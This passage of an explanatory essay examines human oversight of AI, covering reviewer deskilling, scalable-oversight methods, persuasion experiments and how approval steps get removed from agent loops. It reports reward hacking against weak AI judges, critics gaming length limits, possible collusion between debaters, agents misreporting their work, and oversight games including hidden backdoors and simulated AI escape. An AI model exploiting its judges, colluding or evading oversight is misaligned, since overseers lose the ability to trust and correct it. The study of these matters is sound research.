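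The endoscopists' results might fit this more hopeful view. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before the AI arrived and 0.063 afterwards, so perhaps they missed only growths that mattered less. But advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could not have ruled out a rise or fall of up to about half. The study also doesn't show that the doctors used the attention they saved for anything more valuable.

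### Scheduled practice without AI

If skills fade from lack of use, organisations can require people to use them. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend "AI-off practice", periods of ordinary work or simulation with the system switched off. They also want hospitals to measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular unassisted exercises for reviewers and rotations between assisted and unassisted versions of the same work.

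Regular practice without an assistant seems to reduce output only moderately. Suppose an assistant doubles a developer's output, and the developer works without it one day in ten. Over ten days, the developer does the work of 19 unassisted days instead of 20, a loss of 5 percent. If the assistant multiplies output by ten, the loss is 9 percent. The loss can never exceed 10 percent, but the practice day will seem more wasteful as the assistant improves.

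There is less evidence that such practice works. The Polish doctors were already getting something like it, since they did 648 of the 1,382 later examinations (47 percent) without AI. Their unassisted detection rate fell anyway. Either the fall had another cause, such as workload, or unassisted work on nearly half of patients was not enough to prevent it. In either case, we can't assume that an occasional practice day would preserve reviewers' skills.

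Unassisted work may not give people enough feedback to maintain their skills. An endoscopist who overlooks a polyp usually doesn't learn of it that day, so a bad habit can go uncorrected for months. Practice sessions for developers could use old faults with known causes, or planted errors, so that developers find out immediately what they missed. The sessions could also include the rare failures that Bainbridge argues operators most need to prepare for, which seldom occur in ordinary work. No trial has yet tested whether such practice preserves a reviewer's ability to catch an AI system's mistakes.

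People also have to practice without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in a second pilot despite clearer warnings. These were paid online workers with little reason to care about learning, but a deadline would also tempt an employee to use AI. Practice can only preserve skills that people already had, so it won't help with work that human reviewers could never judge.

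### When juniors never do the work

Scheduled practice mainly helps people who learned their trade before AI. Junior developers traditionally learn by doing simpler work, such as small fixes, which a coding assistant can most easily take over. Shen and Tamkin note that in several fields AI speeds up the least experienced workers the most, which gives employers a reason to have them use it from their first day.

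The effect on an organisation would be slow. Suppose a company's developers have 30-year careers, spread evenly, and everyone hired after the AI assistant arrives learns only with its help. Two thirds of the developers will still have learned the work without AI after ten years, and one third after 20. Suppose also that those who learned the old way catch 90 percent of serious faults and the others catch 50 percent. The average catch rate then falls from 90 to 70 percent in 15 years and to 50 percent in 30, or little more than one percentage point a year. Nobody would notice the decline without testing people unaided, and the company's output with the assistant could keep rising in the meantime.

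Those figures are invented, and the outcome is not inevitable. People can also learn from an AI assistant. The programmers who asked about concepts learned as much as those without AI, and a well-designed AI tutor avoided most of the harm to the high-school students. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study used existing records and covered only six doctors, so the result needs repeating, but it conflicts with the assumption that AI must stunt beginners.

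What juniors learn probably depends on whether their employer gives them time to learn. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants who had the assistant write everything finished fastest but scored 39 percent. An employer who rewards finished work will tend to encourage that approach. Slower training also costs the employer money now, while much of the benefit comes years later and may go to another company if the developer has left.

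A company that waited until the twentieth year to restore unassisted skills would struggle, because its only teachers would be the remaining third of its developers, all in the last ten years of their careers and many long out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues warn of organisations in which nobody left understands the work well enough to oversee it. A reviewer in such a company might still notice that the assistant was behaving strangely, but switching it off would stop the payment system, because nobody could keep it running by hand.

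## Checking work that exceeds the reviewer's ability

Developers who stay in excellent practice by tracing faults every week without the coding assistant can still be given work they cannot judge. Suppose the assistant rewrites how the payment software handles simultaneous requests, changing 4,000 lines in 60 files. A rested and sceptical developer with 20 years' experience reads every line and finds nothing wrong. The developer would approve the change whether it was sound or contained a fault that nobody could find by reading in the time available.

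The checkability premise fails here because the work is too hard to judge in the time available. Practice may restore reviewers' lost skills, but it can't make this work easy to check. To tell the two problems apart, an organisation could give the same samples of good and bad work to its usual reviewers and to the best experts it can find. If the experts do much better, the usual reviewers lack skill, but if the experts fail too, the work is too hard to check.

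### When checking is easier than producing

The main reason for optimism is that checking an answer often takes far less ability than finding it. Solving a sudoku puzzle can take an hour, while checking a completed grid takes a minute or two. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to show in 2018 how a weak verifier can judge claims about computations that it could never carry out itself. If most work were much easier to check than to do, people could supervise systems much more capable than themselves.

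A mathematical proof in a formal language comes closest to the ideal. A small program can verify that each step follows from earlier ones, so the reviewer doesn't need to understand the proof or trust whoever produced it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, though the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. A proof that payment software never charges a customer twice is of little use if its definition of "charge" leaves out subscription renewals.

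Developers can only partly check a large code change. They can run a change to payment software on thousands of test payments, but a fault may appear only when two requests arrive within the same millisecond. One failed test is enough to justify rejecting the change, but approving it requires some reason to believe that no serious fault remains.

Long-term strategic advice is even harder to check. Suppose an AI system recommends that a company spend ten years building its own payment network. A director can check the arithmetic and the sources, but not whether the plan is wise. The results will take years to appear and will be mixed with the effects of other events, and the company will never learn how the alternative would have turned out. The director's approval may depend mostly on how persuasive the advice is.

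*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists kinds of work that have no known correct answer to check against, including open-ended research, trade-offs between values, and summaries of long material such as the record of what a coding agent did. The difficulty of checking summaries matters for human approval because people who supervise agents often rely on them.

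One response is to delegate to AI only work that people can judge. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) describes a research project that followed this rule in using AI to screen thousands of papers. The criterion for including a paper was clear enough that a reviewer could evaluate any single decision, though checking every decision would have used up most of the time saved. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the company from using AI for its ten-year plan, and perhaps for the 4,000-line change as well.

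### Test scores above the experts'

AI systems now outscore human experts on some very hard question sets. The best-known is GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65 percent right, or 74 percent after discounting questions they later identified as flawed. Skilled people from other fields got 34 percent right after more than half an hour with web access, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing.

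GPT-4 scored 39 percent on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now leads with 96.3 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement claims the model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult math problems.

People often compare the experts' 65 percent with models' recent scores, as the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* does while conceding that the comparison is imperfect. The 65 percent comes from an extended set of 546 questions, whereas models usually take the Diamond set. The Diamond set has 198 questions that most non-experts got wrong, but that experts either answered correctly or got wrong and then recognised their mistake. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that experts scored about 81 percent on Diamond.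 The best model therefore leads them by about 15 points rather than 31.

These scores don't measure how well people can oversee a model. The experts answered the questions from scratch, while a reviewer sees a proposed answer and the reasons for it. This could make the task easier, because a chemist may be able to follow a solution they couldn't have found. It could also make it harder, since the dermatologists who saw an AI system's sources switched from correct answers to wrong ones. A model's score on questions with known answers is also a poor guide to the quality of its longer work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored about 45 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a rating of professional tasks from 44 occupations, despite doing better on other tests. To measure oversight, researchers would have to show people sound and unsound work from a strong model and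 count how much of each they accept.

### AI that out-persuades champion debaters

When reviewers can't check work directly, they have to rely more on the explanation, which may be convincing without being correct. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested how persuasive AI systems are compared with skilled people. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

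In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers assigned participants to a human or an AI at random and didn't tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted participants' ratings compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems shifted them.

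| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans | Additional effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

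The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also could hardly tell when a persuader was wrong. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with their feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

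A reviewer who gets information only from the system under review is in a similar position. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes leave about 23 seconds to read and check each one. A developer with a long justification for the 4,000-line change can check a few of its claims, but the assistant chose which claims to include. Agents sometimes misreport their own work, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that even truthful evidence can mislead people, depending on how a system frames it.

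The participants in these experiments, however, were giving opinions on policy rather than checking work for errors. A developer with test results and an independent record of what the assistant did would have more evidence to judge by. The researchers also told the AI to persuade, which most companies don't tell their coding assistants to do. The effect faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but that offers little protection at an approval prompt, where the action takes effect as soon as the reviewer agrees. Limiting the length of the assistant's explanations might help more, though nobody has tested this with people who approve an agent's actions.

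### Critics, debates and smaller parts

Scalable oversight is research into how a person or a weaker AI system can supervise a more capable one. Most proposals use AI to help the reviewer.

The simplest method is critique, in which a second model looks for faults in the first one's work. For example, the critic might report that new payment code charges a customer twice if a request times out at a certain moment. The developer could not have found this fault by searching all 4,000 lines of code, but can test the critic's specific claim by recreating the timeout and checking for a double charge.

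Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critique with AI models in every role. A strong model solved programming or logic problems, and a weaker one judged whether each solution was correct. For five pairs of models, they compared the judge's scores with the solver alone and with a critic added. The critic helped in three pairs, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

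In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judge also did less of its own checking after receiving a critique, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony. This resembles automation bias in people. Elasky and colleagues conclude that critique helps when the critic is better than the judge and the judge verifies what the critic says. They tested only five pairs, so this is still a hypothesis that fits the data.

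A second method is to break the work into parts that people can check. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two versions, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, which divide a hard evaluation into simpler ones and recombine the results. But small errors add up. If a reviewer judges each of 20 parts correctly 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of judging all 20 correctly is 36 percent. Checking each part separately also misses faults that come only from how the parts interact. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), evidence for checking a model's intermediate steps comes mainly from mathematics and code, where a step often has a verifiable answer. Open-ended work by agents often has no such answers.

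Debate is meant to reduce the number of parts a person has to check. Suppose two models disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. One gives a value for the halfway point, and the other picks the half it claims contains the mistake. They repeat this with the disputed half, halving it each round, so after 20 rounds only about one step remains for the human judge to check. This works if the dispute can be narrowed to something with a clear answer and the judge gets that answer right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

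### Debate with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler form of debate in experiments with 507 people. The participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and chose again. Among the participants who began with a false belief about the general subject, about half of the total, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent.

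Another group talked to a single AI adviser that argued for the true statement half the time and the false one otherwise. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which is no real change, but their confidence increased. Researchers call this consultancy, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that ordinary use of AI has the same structure, in which one model presents its answer and a person decides whether to accept it. A working assistant would be right much more than half the time, but when it was wrong, nobody would point this out to the person.

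The results are encouraging for debate, but fairly weak. Judging by the percentages, the debate group had about 90 people and the other group about 80, so the nine-point difference in their final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The debate group also had more room to improve, since it started below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Even after a debate, people were wrong about 42 percent of the time. The best method combined several people's votes, giving more weight to confident ones, and reached 65.3 percent accuracy. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

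Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant. The format may need to suit the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreements step by step instead of arguing. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest AI judge's results by 6.3 percent on average but made stronger judges' results slightly worse.

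### Training a model against a weak judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its solutions. As training went on, the judge accepted more solutions but fewer were correct, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a behavior called reward hacking. The result supports part of the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe, in which training on careless approvals produces work that is easier to approve, though in this experiment the reviewer was a model rather than a person.

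The researchers then added a critic, trained to convince the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. Training with the correct answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed almost half of the gap.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early tests its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but sometimes kept the critic from explaining a real fault properly. Debate and the persuasion experiments both suggest that a system that can produce many arguments quickly has an advantage over whoever must evaluate them, whether or not the arguments are sound.

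### Scaling laws for oversight

If AI systems keep improving, it matters how quickly oversight gets harder as the gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a contest between an overseer, called the Guard, and a stronger system that tries to defeat it, called Houdini. They rate both with Elo scores, the system chess players use. If the Guard's score is E_G and Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

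p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

When their scores are equal, the Guard wins half the time. If Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one time in 11. Each further 400 points divides the Guard's odds by ten, so an overseer whose score stays the same wins less often as Houdini's score rises.

Engels and colleagues use a public ranking of chatbots to measure a model's general ability, separately from its score in one of these contests. They assume the contest score stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once nothing more can be gained. The slope differs between contests, and between Guard and Houdini in the same contest. A steep slope for the Guard means a better overseer improves oversight a lot.

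They measured these slopes in four games between AI models, then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players through discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the correct answer | 51.7% |
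| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The 51.7 percent for debate is barely above the 50 percent a judge would get by tossing a coin, so it is less impressive than it looks beside the other figures. The estimate for code is the most relevant to the coding assistant. In the code game, greater general ability helped the attacker more than the Guard, mainly because more capable models more often wrote a hidden function that worked. They were no better at hiding the functions that did work.

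The estimates already allow for a method called nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step:

p(all n steps) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Adding steps to a chain of overseers helps only in games where the overseer already has an advantage over an equally able model. Suppose Guard (the overseer) and Houdini (the model being overseen) gain equally from general ability, and the target model is 400 points above the first Guard. If neither role has an advantage between equally able models, one step succeeds 9 percent of the time, while two steps of 200 points succeed 24 percent of the time each, or 6 percent together. If the Guard instead has a 400-point advantage between equally able models, one step succeeds 50 percent of the time, while two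 steps succeed 76 percent of the time each, or 58 percent together.

The study offers a way to measure whether a particular check keeps working as AI systems become more capable, but its figures do not estimate how often people will lose control of AI. The Guards were AI models, the Houdinis misbehaved because they were instructed to, and many of the hidden functions would have been obvious to a human programmer. Real systems might also leave traces that a game does not include. Later work has tested parts of this approach with newer models, but no 2026 result gives comparable success rates for human overseers.

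### What the reviewer still has to trust

A developer who can recreate a fault that a critic reported doesn't need to trust the critic, but when the critic reports nothing, the developer has to trust that it would have found and reported any serious fault. Suppose one change in ten has a serious fault, and the critic finds 80 percent of these without raising false alarms. When it reports nothing, the chance of a serious fault falls from 10 percent to about 2 percent. But if the critic can't detect the kind of fault this assistant produces, the chance is still 10 percent, and the developer can't tell the two cases apart from the empty report.

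Planted faults can show how often the critic misses known kinds of error, but not whether it would report a fault that another AI system had hidden on purpose. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, the same model argued both sides, which makes shared blind spots more likely. A company could use a critic from a different developer, though models trained on much of the same text may still overlook the same faults.

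## Turning an assistant into an agent

A second model that criticises the coding assistant's work protects the payment software only if a developer reads the criticism before the change takes effect. Whether that happens depends on the assistant's setup, which the company can alter at any time. The persistence premise, that the arrangement stays assistive, therefore depends on how easily people can remove the approval step and how much they gain from doing so.

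"Assistant" describes how a model is used, not what kind of model it is. A model that can work out how to repair a payment fault can do so whether or not a person must approve the repair.

### The loop

In outline, a scaffold turns a chat model into an agent like this:

```
1  history = the developer's request
2  repeat:
3      action = ask the model for its next action, given the history
4      if the action is "finished": stop
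5      if the developer does not approve the action: stop    <- HUMAN APPROVAL
6      result = run the action
7      add the action and the result to the history
```

Line 5 is the only place where a person decides anything after the start. If someone deletes it, line 6 runs whatever line 3 produced, and the other lines work as before. The model receives the same request and the same results, so it is no less able to do the work. Nobody needs to retrain the model or even have access to it. In many products, removing line 5 means changing a setting.

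Working scaffolds can be nearly this short. According to PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page, the agent in mini-swe-agent, a free program for repairing software, is about 100 lines of Python, plus a little more code to connect it to a model and a computer. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) explains that the program extracts a command from the model's written reply and runs it in bash, a standard program for typing commands to a computer. Bash is its only tool, but bash commands can search files, edit them and run tests.

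### AutoGPT and SWE-agent

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 as a model that answers messages. That same month, Toran Bruce Richards, a programmer outside the company, published AutoGPT, an open-source scaffold that turned it into an agent. AutoGPT had the model break a user's goal into smaller tasks and work through them by browsing the web and managing files. Someone soon gave a version called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity.

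These early agents were easy to build but not very capable. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 real faults in popular Python software. They compared a single answer, a loop with ordinary shell commands, and a loop with commands they had designed for language models.

| Setup for GPT-4 Turbo | Faults repaired | Average cost per successful repair |
|---|---|---|
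| One answer, after a search program had picked out relevant files | 2.7% | $0.13 |
| Loop with ordinary shell commands | 11.0% | $1.46 |
| Loop with SWE-agent's commands | 18.0% | $1.67 |

The plain loop quadrupled the success rate of an unchanged model, and better commands raised it by another 64 percent. Small design choices also affected performance. The agent repaired 18 percent of the faults when it saw files 100 lines at a time but only 12.7 percent when it saw whole files. It did worse with a search tool that showed one result at a time than with no search tool.

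Even the best setup failed to fix more than four in five faults, so a company would have had little reason to let it work alone. Yang and colleagues also tested Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which anyone could download, and found that they performed poorly as agents. Llama 3 could process only about 8,000 tokens (fragments of words) at once, which is too few for a long session.

### Minimal scaffolds in 2026

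For repairing ordinary software faults, the model now matters much more than the scaffold, the loop that turns it into an agent. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard covers 500 repair tasks that human experts checked, and nearly all its entries use the same scaffold, mini-swe-agent. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0 percent at $1.29 a task, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 93.0 percent at four cents a task. With the same scaffold, GPT OSS 120B scored 33.6 percent and Command A scored 7.8 percent.

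Elaborate scaffolds used to raise success rates more than they do now. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares results from the minimal scaffold mini-swe-agent with the best scores that companies reported for their own scaffolds. The companies' scores were higher by 10.9 percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher with the minimal scaffold (88.6 percent) than with Anthropic's own product (85.8 percent).

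These scores may overstate the models' ability. Vals AI has stopped updating the leaderboard because the best models solve nearly everything, and models may have seen some of the repairs in training. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, used a different set of 642 tasks, cut the agents off from the internet and had engineers correct or remove faulty tasks. They ran three models in three scaffolds each. The scaffold explained 0.3 percent of the variation in success, the model 2.7 percent and the task 32 percent. Two models' success rates varied by less than two percentage points between scaffolds, but Inkling's varied by 7.5. The agents couldn't look up the published repairs during the test, but they could still have memorised them in training.

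A better scaffold mainly saves time and money. On the long programming tasks in *LoLBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 14 with each of two scaffolds, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent, but mini-swe-agent took 3.2 times as long and cost 2.8 times as much. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests that a few basic tools raise the success rate steeply, and that further work on the scaffold improves safety and convenience more than it increases the number of completed tasks. The paper calls this a "guiding intuition" rather than a measurement. If it is right, someone who only wants finished work can leave out the safety features and still get nearly as much done.

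### Models that anyone can download

A company that offers a model only through its own servers can close a customer's account, but it can't cut off users of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. These users choose their own scaffold. The developer can't make them keep the model in an assistive mode, and probably won't find out if they delete line 5.

Open-weight models are now good enough for this to matter. In tests by Dan and colleagues, the open-weight Kimi K3 solved 97.5 percent of the tasks with the minimal scaffold, compared with 99.4 percent for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. The gap was wider on the 51 hardest tasks, where Kimi K3 solved 88.2 percent and Claude Opus 5 solved 98.0 percent.

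Vals AI's results give a rough idea of how long it takes open-weight models to catch up with closed ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a closed model from February 2026, scored 78.8 percent. By 1 September, the open-weight GLM-5.3 had reached 95.4 percent. Open-weight models therefore took less than about seven months to overtake one of the strongest closed models on this test. Catching up could take longer for harder work or for abilities that the test doesn't measure. But if developers of closed models withheld a dangerous kind of autonomy from their customers, they might delay its spread only by about the time open-weight models need to catch up.

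### More tools for acting

An agent also needs tools that let it take actions. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. It divided them into tools for reading data, tools for reasoning, and "action" tools, which change something, for example by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment.

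Action tools rose from 27 percent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21 to 71 percent. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. The number of software packages that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the packages, and he counted each download as one use of every tool in the package. A developer might also try a package only once. The figures are better evidence of what developers want agents to be able to do than of what agents do.

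They also don't show that people have stopped approving actions. Stein points out that an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure it, not on which tools it has. He cites a survey in which 68 percent of the people deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person had to intervene. These agents were no longer strictly assistive, since they could take several steps without approval, but their deployers kept some control.

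### The economic case for removing the reviewer

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI should work as a tool. He described a tool as calculating which action would best achieve some aim and summarising the results for a person, whereas an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that a tool could be extremely useful and much safer than an agent, and that it should be our default picture of future AI.

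In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that tool AIs will not remain tools, because the people who build and use them are under pressure to turn them into agents. Gwern claims that agents are both worth more money and more intelligent than tools.

The economic claim starts from Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if the person takes half the time, the process can become at most twice as fast.

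The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as the AI gets faster. Suppose the coding assistant takes 10 minutes to make a repair and the developer takes another 10 to review it. Skipping the review cuts the total from 20 minutes to 10, which doubles the speed. If a new model makes the repair in one minute, skipping the same review cuts the total from 11 minutes to one, which makes the work 11 times as fast.

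Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later, players let the programs suggest moves and chose among the suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly prepare the programs' openings. Chess players soon learned from their results that human choices were making their play worse. But a company that removes its reviewers may go years without the kind of rare disaster they had been preventing, so its results could make removal look wise even when it isn't.

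Reviewers also cost money. An often-repeated figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, which puts human oversight at 70 to 75 percent of variable running costs for an agent that handles customer service at a bank, and the model's tokens at 20 to 25 percent. The article bases this on the firm's own experience and gives no method or sample, so the figure is best read as an informed estimate for one kind of work. Tokens make up a larger share of the cost when agents write code.

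Even at that price, banks wouldn't review every run. In a related example, opening new accounts, McKinsey expects people to review 10 to 20 percent of an agent's runs. If the customer-service figure is based on a similar share, reviewing every run would multiply the variable costs by about four to eight. McKinsey advises companies to redesign their work so that fewer cases need human intervention, and expects some work to need less oversight as agents become more reliable.

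An agent can still be profitable when review is expensive. In McKinsey's illustration, the cost of opening an account falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30, even with two to four teams of people providing oversight. A bank could keep its reviewers and take most of the savings. It would face pressure to remove them mainly if a competitor had already done so and was charging less.

### The claim about intelligence

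Gwern also makes a more ambitious claim about intelligence, that the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool. This is because an agent can always choose not to act, in which case it works as a tool. The agent will often be better than a tool limited to the data it is given, because it can choose which information to gather, which experiments to run and how long to think.

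Gwern acknowledges that this reasoning assumes the agent has learned when acting is useful, and real agents may not have. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes a model that its developers had trained for use as an agent. On a task of writing missing pieces of code, it scored 66.6 when it answered directly, but 39.6 when it worked in a scaffold for up to ten steps. With 75 steps it reached 63.5, slightly below its score without the scaffold. It could have written the same answer in the first step, but apparently it spent its steps on other things.

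Many of the choices that Gwern counts as actions also take place inside the computer, such as which parts of an input deserve more computation. These don't conflict with human approval, since a model can think about a repair for an hour and then wait for a developer to approve it. Even actions outside the model, such as running tests, can improve its answers when a person approves each one. GPT-4 Turbo repaired four times as many faults in a loop because it could see the results of its commands, and it would presumably have repaired about as many if a patient person had approved each command at line 5. The claim about intelligence is therefore a reason to build the loop, but the reason to delete line 5 is mostly economic.

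### Armstrong's shorter argument

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives a more compact argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The AI is itself one of those resources, and may be the most effective one. For almost any goal, the best plan would then be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This step need not be explicit in the plan, which might just have people consult the AI constantly and always follow its advice.

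A reader objected that a tool given a finite task and told to stop wouldn't create an agent that carries on indefinitely. The reply was that an AI can suggest a plan and stop, but the plan may still turn the AI into an agent. Both points seem right. Limiting what the AI does doesn't limit what people do on its advice, but the AI has less reason to recommend a permanent agent when asked for a plan with a definite end.

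Armstrong's argument is about an AI that searches very widely for the best plan, and the discussion doesn't settle how far it applies to real systems. A modest version already applies to them. If a company asked its coding assistant how to repair faults faster, "stop approving each of my commands" would be an obvious answer, and on average a correct one. The assistant could give this advice without having any goal of its own. Another reader asked how to keep people from making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

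### What Claude Code's users have done

The way people use Claude Code fits this worry. The product asks for approval before many commands, but users can turn the prompts off with bypass mode or write rules that allow certain commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have either used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for bash commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

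As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written their own rule for bash commands. Five percent allowed any command. Another 43 percent allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, because a Python program can also delete a folder or send a file to another computer. Some of these users may not have realised how much they had allowed. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

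Some users who have turned off prompts at least once may have done so only for an experiment on a computer with nothing valuable on it. The 62 percent figure therefore overstates how many people routinely work without approval, and the 25 percent of sessions is a better guide. Both figures come from people who chose to use a coding agent. Even so, a large share of these users removed the approval step without a competitor or an AI persuading them to.

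Teams using auto mode, Anthropic's automated screening, complete about 25 percent more code changes. Anthropic did not compare randomly chosen groups, so busier teams choosing auto mode may explain some of the difference. If auto mode caused the whole difference, a company with 40 developers would gain the output of about ten more by changing a setting.

From 14 August 2026, Anthropic started new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to make auto mode their default too. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Administrators can still turn auto mode off for a whole organisation.

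The new default also adds a check for many people who had been running commands with none, because auto mode sets aside their broadest rules so that the classifier sees those commands too. The software company Gusto adopted it because tiresome prompts were leading its engineers to bypass checks entirely. Human testers caught so few dangerous commands that the classifier may well be the safer reviewer for ordinary errors. But the persistence premise is that a person continues to approve the system's actions, and these users stopped doing so once a more convenient option was available.

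Humans still review some of the work after agents finish it. Engineers at Adobe review finished changes, and the robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight and reviews their work in the morning. This resembles ordinary management, and it may be enough when a mistake affects only the proposed change, but it comes too late to prevent anything irreversible that an agent does overnight.

### Training, bounded services and restricted access

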